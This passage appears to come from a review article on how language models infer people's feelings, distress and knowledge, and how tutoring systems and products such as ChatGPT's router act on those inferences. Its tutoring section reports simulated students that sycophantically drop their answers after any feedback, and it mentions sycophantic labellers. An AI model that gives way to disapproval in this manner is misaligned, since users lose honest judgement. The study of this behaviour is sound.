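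In the second study, a language model also used Gemini's description to rewrite the robot's apology, so a participant who appeared to be laughing heard a compliment on the laugh before the apology. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology to a fixed one. Gemini's descriptions matched the self-reports about equally well in both groups (0.697 for those who preferred the adapted apology and 0.678 for the rest), so participants' preference for the adapted apology was a poor guide to the descriptions' accuracy.

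*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), by El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, separates two parts of a feeling. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation runs from calm to excited. The researchers trained models on observers' ratings of podcast speech and tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated themselves immediately afterwards. They measured agreement by the concordance correlation coefficient,

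CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²),

where x is the prediction, y is the self-report, cov is their covariance, σ² is a variance and μ a mean. Identical scores give 1 and unrelated scores give 0. The last term lowers the coefficient if predictions run consistently high or low, so bias counts against a model, though the result does not show its direction.

A speech model's agreement on activation was 0.48 with observers' ratings of the monologues but only 0.03 with the speakers' own ratings. For models that read transcripts, agreement on valence was just over 0.6 with observers and just over 0.3 with speakers. The open-weight language model gpt-oss-20B, which had no special training for the task, matched speakers' ratings at 0.34 on valence and 0.04 on activation. Human observers matched them about as poorly as the models did, at 0.30 on valence and −0.04 on activation.

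Calm is one end of the activation scale, so these results matter for any labeller that outputs "calm". Outsiders could barely judge how calm these speakers felt, even when the outsiders agreed with each other. A controller that stays silent whenever the label is "calm" would therefore rely on the part of the feeling that is hardest to observe.

Human observers agreed with self-reports much more closely in a second dataset, where actors rated their own feelings after watching recordings of themselves. Agreement was 0.56 on activation and 0.78 on valence. However, people who rate their feelings from a recording are partly observers too, so these self-reports may make labellers look more accurate about feelings than they are.

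Predictions were also better when people talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B rate each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5. Agreement between the model's own valence predictions and self-reports was 0.8 for monologues rated 5 and near zero for those rated 1 or 2. But the model rated significance from the same words it used to judge valence, so the significance ratings may partly reflect how plainly the speaker stated a feeling.

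### Distress by severity and by model

Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, found that many language models overstate distress, the opposite of what we would expect if training for pleasant conversation made them see calm everywhere. They took 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. About four people who shared the forum's identity and knew where the post came from rated each writer's distress as none, mild, or moderate and above. The combined rating is the reference label, so it reflects the judgement of informed readers, not the writer's own report.

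People who did not know the forum also rated the posts. The table shows how often each labeller's rating was more or less severe than the community's. The last two columns cover about 240 posts that the researchers drew at random, before using keywords and a language model to find more posts about distress.

| | Too severe, all posts | Too mild, all posts | Too severe, random posts | Too mild, random posts |
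|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% | – | – |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% | 6.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 23.2% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction-tuned version | 42.3% | 3.3% | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B, reasoning version | 42.5% | 3.8% | 38.4% | 5.1% |

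GPT-5's errors look balanced in the table but vary with severity. Like Gemini, it overstated distress in about half of the posts that the community rated "none", which Aquilina and colleagues call an inflated expectation of distress. It also understated distress in 39% of the posts in the top category, or 47% when it reasoned at length. Its ratings therefore erred towards "mild" at both ends of the scale. Uncertainty alone could cause this, because errors at each end can only go in one direction.

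That explanation does not work for the open-weight models. They correctly classified about 85% of the posts in the top category but only 44% of those rated none or mild, so they tended to overestimate severity. Claude Opus 4 tended to underestimate it. Among "mild" posts, where a rating can be wrong in either direction, its rating was too mild in 33.6% of cases and too severe in 12.5%.

Two open-weight models wrote explanations that suggest how the overstatement arises, although such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer. In one post, a man asks how other high earners without families feel and says he has lost all hope. The task instructions listed explicit hopelessness as a sign of at least moderate distress, and both models gave that rating because of the phrase. Nothing else in the post suggested that the man was struggling to cope with daily life.

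Human outsiders sometimes made the opposite mistake and underestimated distress when writers played down their feelings. One veteran insisted that he was not in crisis, but described going to sleep with clenched hands, unsure whether he was having a heart attack. Veterans put his distress in the top category, while outsiders called it mild. A sycophantic labeller that accepted his claim not to be in crisis would also underestimate his distress.

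The experiment tests how models label text when they read it as outsiders, in a separate call. The writers were addressing other forum members, and no controller used the ratings. If the models were more inclined to see calm when talking to these people themselves, the experiment would not have shown it. But a general tendency towards "calm" does not fit the evidence for models used as outside readers. A product that moves distressed users to another model, as ChatGPT can, might move too many of them if it relied on Olmo and too few if it relied on Claude Opus 4.

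### Satisfaction and frustration

Satisfaction would seem to be the feeling a labelling model is most likely to overrate, especially when it judges conversations with an assistant like itself. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of judgement with gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, now several generations old. Thirteen professional annotators held 223 conversations with assistants that answered questions about Microsoft's cloud service. They then rated their own conversations from 1 to 4 for whether the user would be satisfied, so the reference label came from the person who had been the user.

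The model's direct answers had a root-mean-square error of 1.19 points, a measure that gives large mistakes extra weight. Averaging the four possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, reduced the error to 0.90. Guessing the average score for every conversation would have done better than either, with an error of 0.82.

These figures do not show whether the scores were too high or too low, but the correlations show that bias was not the only problem. The averaged score had a correlation of 0.14 with the users' ratings, so even after the best linear adjustment it would explain about 2% of the variance in those ratings. If a labeller overestimates satisfaction, subtracting a constant from its scores cannot help much if they are only weakly related to satisfaction.

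Hashemi and colleagues got much better results by also asking eight narrower questions, such as whether the answers were concise and cited suitable sources. Using ratings of simulated conversations, a small neural network learned how each annotator's satisfaction related to the model's answers to the questions. This reduced the error to 0.42 and raised the correlation to 0.35. Without the adjustment for individual annotators, the error was 0.60. People use a four-point scale differently, so a labeller that ignores this may seem biased about one user and accurate about another who felt the same.

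*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied frustration in 555 real conversations with a deployed system that books appointments and transfers callers. Three in-house experts judged whether each user was frustrated, with moderate agreement, and the company's staff resolved the disagreements. About a third of the users counted as frustrated. The system's own detector, which looked for insults and negative words, found only 1% of the frustrated users.

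| Model and prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 66% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no examples | 99% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, two examples | 96% | 84% |

GPT-4o would label about 43% of the users as frustrated without examples and about 24% with two examples. The two example conversations reversed its bias by moving its criterion from lenient to strict. Its ability to tell the groups apart changed much less, as d′ fell from about 2.7 to 2.3. If the controller transfers frustrated users to a person, the prompt without examples would cause unnecessary transfers, and the prompt with two examples would leave a third of the frustrated users with the machine.

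Many false alarms came from long negotiations in which a user calmly turned down one appointment after another. The models mistook the repeated refusals for frustration. A preference for smooth conversation would make that mistake less likely. The models still needed the whole conversation. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's average F1 over the two categories fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it saw only the user's last message. That message may be just a plain "no", for instance from a user who can come only after six and has been offered yet another daytime appointment.

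### Other reasons for a label to lean

Many of these texts don't make clear what the writer felt, so a labeller may fall back on a default, which does not necessarily come from conversational training. The choice of test posts also matters. Aquilina and colleagues had searched for posts with signs of distress, and Gemini's rate of overstatement was about nine points lower among the randomly drawn posts.

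Gender stereotypes are another possible cause. The open-weight models overstated distress in 40–42% of posts from the forums for women, non-binary people and veterans, compared with 27% from the men's forum. The gap between the women's and men's forums would fit a stereotype of women as more easily upset, but the high rate for veterans would not. The forums also differ in how people write and what they consider serious. In one case, for example, veterans treated fear of fireworks as a familiar annual problem and rated it mild, while outsiders rated it at least moderate.

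Telling the models which community a post came from, and showing them examples that its members had rated, lowered overstatement in every forum. It also raised understatement, which rose from 8% to 17% in the women's forum. The models may have learned the community's standards, or they may have applied a cruder idea of what doesn't bother its members. Li and colleagues found that adding the author's age, gender and race to the prompt made almost no practical difference to the five models they tested. A direct test for gender bias would give a model the same text twice and change only the writer's stated gender.

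Culture is harder to assess, because most of these studies used English texts from people in the United States or Britain. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study by Gabriel and colleagues in which GPT-4 replied with less empathy to Black people who posted about their mental health than to White people who did. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 misread their feelings, because a model could judge how someone feels correctly and still reply with less empathy.

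Safety training could also explain overstated distress. A developer who fears missing a suicidal user may train a model to treat doubtful cases as serious, which would counteract any preference for "calm". This explanation fits the open-weight models but not Claude Opus 4, whose developer also trains for safety. Post-training clearly matters, since the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 overstated distress almost twice as often as the reasoning version. But instruction tuning brought the smaller Olmo and Ministral models closer to the community's ratings, so instruction tuning cannot be the only source of the error.

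Large biases can appear even before such training. Aquilina and colleagues tested versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in their initial training text. The version trained without computer code rated 96% of posts "none", and the one trained without Reddit rated 99% "mild". This shows that training text alone can produce a bias, but these models could hardly do the task, so the result doesn't establish that the larger models acquired their biases in the same way.

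### The direction of error for each state

| State | Reference label | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Distress rated none or mild | Community readers | Too severe in the open-weight models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; slightly too mild in Claude Opus 4 (Aquilina and colleagues) |
| Distress rated moderate or above | Community readers | Too mild in 39–47% of cases for GPT-5; usually right in the open-weight models (Aquilina and colleagues) |
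| Hope, gratitude, inspiration | People's own reports | Too often missed (Sun and colleagues) |
| Strength of anger and fear | Authors' own words | Often too weak in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B (Shu and colleagues) |
| Mood during a task with a robot | Observers' descriptions | More positive wording from Gemini 2.5 (Hong and colleagues) |
| Calm or excited | Speakers' own ratings | Almost no agreement, direction unknown (El-Tawil and colleagues) |
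| Satisfaction | Users' own ratings | Large errors, direction unknown (Hashemi and colleagues) |
| Frustration | In-house experts | Reported too often by GPT-4o without examples and too rarely with two (Hernandez Caralt and colleagues) |

A bias towards conversational smoothness would explain the weakened anger and fear, Gemini's positive wording and the understated distress, but not the missed hope and gratitude or the overstated distress in mild posts. If a designer assumed that every labeller leans towards "calm" and lowered the threshold for offering help to compensate, the change would catch some of the distress that Claude Opus 4 misses. With Olmo, which already raises too many false alarms, it would add more.

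## What students' answers reveal about inferred knowledge

A student's knowledge is easier to check than a student's feelings. If a labeller reports that a student can divide fractions, the student's answer to the next fraction question is evidence for or against the report, and no observer has to guess at the student's inner state. A tutoring system can also use the label to decide what to teach next.

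A single answer is weak evidence of what a student knows, because students sometimes guess correctly and sometimes make mistakes with methods they know. Researchers therefore compare predicted answers with actual ones over thousands of questions. Knowledge tracing means estimating what a student knows from their past answers.

### Predicting the next answer

*Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on records from ASSISTments, an online platform for practising school mathematics. The full dataset has 1.7 million answers from 5,000 students, mostly in grades 6 to 8. For 500 of these students, each model read the student's record so far, including questions, answers and any hints, then predicted whether the student would get a particular next question right and exactly what the student would write. Each model made about 27,700 predictions.

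| Model | Accuracy when the student was right | Accuracy when the student was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.2% | 43.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.4% | 12.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, instruction-tuned | 56.5% | 51.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, reasoning version | 63.6% | 44.6% | 55.8% |

Always predicting "right" would have scored 51.3%, so the models got little from the histories, and reading 400 earlier answers instead of 50 did not help them tell success from failure. Llama predicted success for 85% of the students who succeeded and about 87% of those who failed. A controller that offered extra help only when Llama predicted failure would have reached about one in eight of the students who were about to go wrong. (Llama's two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 50%, slightly below the published total.)

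Worden and colleagues call this pattern an optimism bias. The table alone does not establish one, because the models had to answer yes or no, and distinguishing optimism from a sensible default of predicting success requires their probabilities. Across the whole dataset, students got 61.5% of questions right. The test set is more evenly balanced only because the researchers picked one right and one wrong answer from each run of ten questions where they could. In ordinary use, a forecaster who knew only the usual success rate would be right most often by always predicting success, and would look even more optimistic than Llama.

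ASSISTments gives no credit if the student asked for a hint or revealed the solution first, so some answers marked wrong were correct as typed. When the typed answer was wrong, Llama predicted it exactly only 3.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% when the student was right. The prompt included the correct answer, so a model could do well on students who were right just by copying it.

### Comparison with knowledge-tracing models

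Dedicated models for this task are much older than language models. Bayesian knowledge tracing, which dates from the 1990s, treats a skill as either known or unknown and keeps a probability L that the student knows it. If s is the chance of a slip and g the chance of a lucky guess, the probability of a right answer is

L(1 − s) + (1 − L)g.

After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule replaces L with

L·s / (L·s + (1 − L)(1 − g)),

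and the model then adds a small allowance for what the student learned from the attempt. With L = 0.5, s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a wrong answer cuts L to 0.11 before that allowance, while a right answer raises it to 0.82. Deep knowledge tracing replaces these formulas with a neural network. The network reads the sequence of skills and results and outputs a probability of success for every skill.

Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, compared a deep knowledge-tracing model with Llama 3 8B on older ASSISTments data. They trained the tracing model on the records of 5,784 students and tested it on 724 others. They tested Llama with and without fine-tuning on the same training records. In the table, AUC measures how well each model's scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

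| Model | AUC | Wrong answers predicted | Right answers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 0.69 | 20% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 64% | 78% |

This experiment used the model's probabilities, which tended to be too optimistic. Hooshyar and colleagues found the cut-off probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones for each model. If a model's probabilities are accurate, that cut-off should equal the overall share of right answers, which was 59% in the test data. The cut-off was 58% for the tracing model and 88% for the original Llama, so a student to whom Llama gave an 85% chance of success was more likely than average to fail. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's cut-off to 62%.

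The original Llama also updated its estimates badly. Between attempts at the same skill, its estimate moved in the wrong direction half the time, for instance rising after a mistake. The rate was 45% after fine-tuning and still high, at 41%, for the tracing model. Some of these moves may be reasonable, since a student can learn from a mistake.

The comparison favours the tracing model because the prompts gave Llama the name of each skill and an identification number for each question, but not the question itself, so Llama could make little use of its knowledge of mathematics. Llama 3 8B is also small and old. Hooshyar and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 and GLM-4 matched deep tracing models at predicting the next answer when the prompts described the material in words. Worden and colleagues supplied the questions but ran no tracing model on their data, so the two studies together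 do not show how a tracing model compares with a current language model that can read the questions.

Worden and colleagues point out that tracing models also have the advantage of learning from many students attempting the same problems. A language model that reads one student's history has no record of how other students did. That would explain poor discrimination, but not why the model errs towards predicting success.

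### Where the optimism could come from

Worden and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from training text. Textbooks and worked solutions mostly show correct reasoning, so a model learns to produce right answers but gets few examples of how students go wrong. Llama often predicts that a student will write the correct answer, which fits this explanation well.

A habit of solving problems cannot be the whole cause, because Llama was still too optimistic when Hooshyar and colleagues' prompts contained no question to solve. Some models could also identify common mistakes, which fits that explanation less well. When Worden and colleagues told models to pick the wrong option that students chose most often, the instruction-tuned Qwen was right 47.9% of the time and Llama 43.6%, compared with 35.8% for guessing. GPT-OSS did no better than guessing.

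Alternatively, training for conversation may leave a model inclined to think well of people. But in both experiments the model was judging a third person's record, not talking to the student, so this inclination would have had to carry over from conversation to forecasting. Neither study compared a model before and after preference training. The instruction-tuned Qwen was the least optimistic of the four large models, but all four had some training as assistants, so this is little evidence of what that training did.

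*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite bias when models read tutoring conversations. Five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged whether a student's response contained a mistake. As the models saw more of the preceding dialogue, the share of responses they marked wrong rose from 56% to 80% on average. In a dataset where three-quarters of the responses were correct, the share of correct responses they recognised fell from 44% to 20%. General leniency towards students would not produce this pattern. The models may have taken a tutor's questions and corrections as signs that the student was still wrong.

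On this evidence, training on correct solutions explains the optimism better than a conversational preference does, though no one has tested either explanation directly. The direction of the bias also depends on the task.

### Models that share a misdiagnosis

A tutor needs to know why an answer is wrong to decide how to help, because a student who multiplied when they should have divided needs different help from one who made an arithmetic slip. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested whether three recent models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5) could tell such causes apart in transcripts from Third Space Learning, an online mathematics tutoring company.

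Each model assigned each of 100 unsuccessful responses to one of five causes: uncertainty, confusion with another problem, the wrong operation, a conceptual gap or a procedural slip. The models could also label a transcript as not containing enough information. Two researchers labelled the same responses independently, then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion, without seeing the models' labels. The models' chance-corrected agreement with the researchers' final labels was between 0.52 and 0.60, while agreement between pairs of models was between 0.76 and 0.78.

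The models agreed so well partly because they made the same mistakes. When the correct answer was any other category, their most common error was to choose "conceptual gap". They chose it in 11 of their 18 judgements about six procedural slips. The models also declined to diagnose in only 9–10% of cases, compared with 21% in the reference. All three reported a conceptual gap for a student whose recording became unclear partway through a division, although nobody could tell what the final answer had been.

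This is hard to reconcile with a preference for thinking well of students, because "conceptual gap" is a harsher judgment than "slip" or "not enough information". The response was already known to have failed, so the task left no room for optimism about whether it was right. The models may instead default to the broadest explanation when there is little evidence. The reference labels are also uncertain, since the two researchers' agreement before discussion was only 0.59, about the same as the models' agreement with the final reference.

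A vote among models removes errors only to the extent that the models make different ones. Suppose three models each mislabel 30% of cases. If their errors were independent, at least two would be wrong in

3(0.3)²(0.7) + (0.3)³ = 21.6% of cases.

Suppose instead that 25% of cases mislead all three models in the same way, and that each model independently gets 6.7% of the rest wrong. Each model is still wrong 30% of the time, but the majority is wrong in 26% of cases. Adding more models with the same weakness could not bring the majority's error rate below 25%.

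Cohn and colleagues found that voting did not improve agreement with the reference. Agreement was 0.57 for the majority label, slightly below Gemini's 0.60, and 0.59 with a newer Gemini model using maximum reasoning. Voting has the same limit as an audit method, since similar models can approve the errors they share.

If a controller acted on these labels, it would reteach ideas to students who had made an arithmetic slip. Cohn and colleagues interviewed a tutor who worried that such students would start to believe they were bad at mathematics. The study did not connect the labels to a tutoring system, so it did not measure that harm.

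### Giving a tutor the wrong diagnosis

Lee and colleagues did make that connection, by changing the diagnosis of a student that a tutor was given and measuring the effects. In their study, the diagnosis is the state label, and the language model acting as tutor is the controller. Five open-weight models each tutored simulated students in 106 scenarios. GPT-5-mini played the students, each with a particular misconception. After up to five turns of tutoring, the student attempted a new problem, and GPT-5-mini also judged whether the answer showed that the student understood.

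| What the tutor received | Success on the new problem |
|---|---|
| True diagnosis and a recommended teaching strategy | 80.6% |
| True diagnosis | 76.6% |
| Diagnosis inferred by a model | 81.3% |
| Only the fact that the student had made an error | 77.9% |
| A model's own judgement of both the error and its cause | 79.1% |
| No such information | 78.5% |
| Deliberately wrong diagnosis | 80.8% |

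The wrong diagnosis was a different misconception of the same broad type, such as another procedural one. Tutors who received it did 4.2 percentage points better than those who received the true diagnosis, a difference that chance could explain. The inferred diagnoses were probably often wrong too. In a separate test with 55 possible misconceptions, the best of the five models identified the right one 54.5% of the time. The experiment could have missed a real benefit of about 5 points, but a benefit well above 10 points is unlikely.

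The choice of evaluator changed the success rate far more than the diagnosis did. In a related experiment with the same tutors and scenarios, GPT-5-mini counted 81.3% of 2,250 dialogues as successes, while a rule that required an exact match with the expected answer counted 42.1%. On 100 clear dialogues, human annotators reported success in 88%, GPT-5-mini in 89% and the exact-match rule in 52%, so the rule missed many answers that people accepted.

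However, changing the evaluator did not make the true diagnosis look more useful. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the evaluator, the success rate was 71.3% with the true diagnosis and 74.5% with the wrong one. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rates were 74.5% and 77.9%. Across the six conditions without a deliberate error, the gap between the best and worst was under 5 points with GPT-5-mini as the evaluator and 3.1 points with the exact-match rule.

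The tutors may have ignored the diagnosis. To test this, Lee and colleagues put it at the start of the prompt and told the tutor to address it directly. Average success was 81.7% with the true diagnosis and 82.1% with the wrong one. But Llama 3.1 8B did 14.2 points worse with the wrong diagnosis, while the other four tutors did slightly better. That gap is about 2.7 standard errors, assuming the two sets of Llama dialogues are independent samples, so at least one tutor may have followed the diagnosis when it was prominent.

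Earlier work also found that tutors make little use of information about the student. Hooshyar and colleagues describe an experiment by Borchers and Shou, who took 75 scenarios from a real tutoring system and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the student's mistakes, the available hints or the skills involved. Replies from Llama 3 and GPT-4o models changed detectably only when the mistakes were missing. The experiment did not depend on a simulated student's recovery, so it independently supports the idea that the controller is the weakest part of the system.

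### Simulated students who recover too easily

The simulated students in Lee and colleagues' experiment may also have corrected their mistakes regardless of what the tutor said. Without tutoring, they solved the new problem only 6.6% of the time, but GPT-5-mini, the model simulating them, solved it 98.1% of the time when it was not playing a student. The model could already solve the problem, so almost any correction might have been enough for the simulated students to solve it too.

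Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this directly in seven other models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer caused by a known misconception. It then received feedback that addressed the misconception, feedback that addressed a different one, or only the news that the answer was wrong. Do and colleagues scored the models by

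F_T − ½(F_M + F_G),

where F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates at which the student switched to the right answer after relevant, mismatched and generic feedback. A student who changed their mind only for a good reason would score close to 1.

On arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B switched to the right answer 96% of the time after relevant feedback, 94% after mismatched feedback and 93% after generic feedback, which gave it a score of 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.09, partly because it was worse at solving the problems without help. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

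The test didn't specify which misconception the models were supposed to have, which makes it somewhat unfair. However, when Do and colleagues first asked for the reasoning behind the wrong answer, the stronger models often described the intended misconception, then abandoned it just as readily. The models rarely gave in with a simple reply such as "You're right, the answer is 57". They usually worked through the problem again and explained the correct answer, so their behaviour is sycophantic only in the loose sense that any hint of disapproval triggers a correction. Fine-tuning one small model on examples of students who held on to their mistakes raised its score on the arithmetic problems by 0.56.

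With students like these, a wrong diagnosis can do almost no harm. In the simulated health programmes, a badly chosen message carried a penalty because the researchers had specified one, whereas here the simulated student may remove the harm. The results do not prove that this happened in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-5-mini was not among the seven models and solving a new problem is harder than correcting an old answer. But they make it unsafe to conclude that real students would learn equally well from a tutor that misunderstood their difficulty.

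Simulated students also make different mistakes from real ones. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models write the student's next turn in real online conversations between tutors and middle-school students. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt made the same error 2.2% of the time, and the best fine-tuned Llama model did so 8.2% of the time. A tutor that learned from simulated mistakes might therefore get little practice with the real ones.

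*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways simulation can make a tutor look better than it is. For example, simulated students may only pretend to be confused, or one model may serve as both student and judge. Of the 88 tutoring studies the paper reviews, 20 explicitly estimated the student's state, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did. Only 10 of the 88 measured learning in people.

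One study suggests that a system's reading of real students can matter. Over five months in high schools, Chung and colleagues compared a fixed sequence of practice problems with one that adjusted the difficulty to signals from each student's work. Students with the adaptive sequence did better on a final exam taken without help. The comparison tested the whole adaptive system, so it does not show how much of the benefit would remain if the system consistently overestimated what students knew.

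## What deployed products show

Commercial chatbots assess the mental states of far more people than any experiment does, and some act on what they detect by switching models, alerting a parent or withholding a reply. Outsiders usually see only the action, so when it is wrong, they may not be able to tell whether the cause was a wrong label, the rule the controller applied to that label, or a later fault.

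### How ChatGPT switches models

By September 2025, ChatGPT had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, for example those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. Whatever detects the distress is the labeller here, and the router is the controller.

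Later that month, OpenAI began testing the system with a broader trigger. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Each switch applied to a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

Someone can write about an emotional topic without being in acute distress, for example by calmly asking for help with a eulogy. A router could recognize that the topic is emotional without judging how the person feels.

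In October, OpenAI (2025) said it would instead send the sensitive parts of a conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster, if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI has released newer models since then, so it is unclear whether this rule still applies in late 2026. In a later update, OpenAI describes safety changes that help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up over time from "subtle or evolving cues". Using earlier messages this way should help with users who only hint at their distress, but it could also keep a warning active after the user has recovered, which would be a form of label persistence.

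### What users inferred about the trigger

Paying users complained that the router overrode their choice of model. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* objected to "silent overrides", and at the time users could not turn the router off or easily see when it had switched models. The Decoder describes tests by a user called Lex, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a model named "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about ChatGPT's own persona or awareness. These are users' findings, and OpenAI's announcements do not describe the trigger in such detail.

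If Lex's tests are typical, the router detects too much emotion. However, complaints are a poor guide to which error is more common, because a user who notices an unwanted switch can object, while a distressed user whom the router misses has no sign that it should have switched.

Even an accurate router would mostly switch harmless messages, because acute distress is rare. If one message in 1,000 showed acute distress, and the router caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about 11 of every 12 switches would involve a harmless message.

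OpenAI's announcements also don't specify what kind of program detects distress. It could be a language model following a prompt, or a small classifier trained on labelled messages. A small classifier, like the webcam network in *Aura*, would have no obvious source of conversational bias, though it could be biased in other ways. The routing complaints therefore give little evidence either way about the effects of conversational training.

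### OpenAI's published emotion classifiers

OpenAI has disclosed more about a set of classifiers it built for research. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, includes the prompts for 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiersV1. Each classifier uses a language model to look for one emotional cue, and no controller acted on the results. The paper names GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as the models that sorted conversations by topic, but does not name the model behind the classifiers.

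The classifiers work in two stages. Five check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or possible dependence on the chatbot. Another 20 look for narrower cues, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. A narrower classifier runs only if a related broad one has returned "yes". Otherwise, the system records "no". This saves computing time, but the narrower classifiers can't catch cues in conversations that the broad ones missed. If each stage caught 80% of true cases and their errors were independent, together they would catch 64%.

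The prompt also allows the model to answer "no" when a message is very short and gives too little information. Because of that instruction, the model could miss quiet distress even if it had no conversational bias.

Another rule pushes the results in the opposite direction. In the part of the study that used volunteers, the narrower classifiers read one message or exchange at a time, and a single "yes" was enough to flag the whole conversation. A classifier with a 2% false-alarm rate per message would flag 64% of 50-message conversations that contained no real cue, assuming independent errors. Phang and colleagues therefore tried an adjusted score,

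1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where N is the number of messages, m is the number flagged, K is the length of a standard conversation, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The score is the chance that K messages drawn at random would include a flagged one. With one flag in 50 messages and K = 10, it is 0.2, not 1. The adjustment left the overall pattern similar but reduced the scores of the heaviest users relative to the rest. The main results use the unadjusted scores.

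Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small internal set of example conversations, but they do not report its sensitivity or specificity. They then ran the classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, which nobody read, to protect users' privacy. Among about 400 users who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations flagged, including for affection and seeking support. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, though a survey question about friendship cannot show whether a user was sad or lonely in a particular conversation.

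The volunteer study allows a closer comparison because its 981 participants, who used ChatGPT daily for 28 days, answered standard questionnaires about loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use of ChatGPT. People who reported more loneliness at the start had more conversations with emotional cues, and people with more social contact had fewer. Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for emotional dependence or problematic use, although two of the broad classifiers were meant to detect signs of those problems.

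The questionnaires and the classifiers measured different things, which may explain the missing pattern. For example, a person can depend on ChatGPT but discuss only spreadsheets with it. The match for loneliness is limited because it is a trend across groups. A classifier that flagged 6% of lonely people's conversations and 3% of everyone else's would produce the same trend but miss most lonely people.

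The volunteers also rated how pleasant and how excited they felt after each daily session. Those ratings would be a better reference than the broader questionnaires for a labeller that judges passing moods. But the 25 classifiers do not estimate mood, and Phang and colleagues compared them with the questionnaires.

### What the GPT-5 addendum measured

OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025, around the time it began routing sensitive messages to the model or shortly before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the update with the version from 15 August. Language models graded the replies, and each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy.

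| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user's intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

On the second test, the failure rate fell from 73% to 7%. But OpenAI built the emotional reliance and mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were bound to be low. The company warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

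These scores measure the model that answers, not the router that decides which messages reach it. The router could miss half of all distressed users without changing any figure in the table. The scores also don't separate recognition from response, since a model may reply better because it notices delusions more often or because it handles them better after noticing them. OpenAI's newer benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts and announced in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), also evaluates replies.

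### Alerts that did not reach parents

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of classifiers, prompts and settings that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive notifications in some high-risk situations. These notifications depend on an inference about the teenager's mental state, and people outside OpenAI can see whether one is sent.

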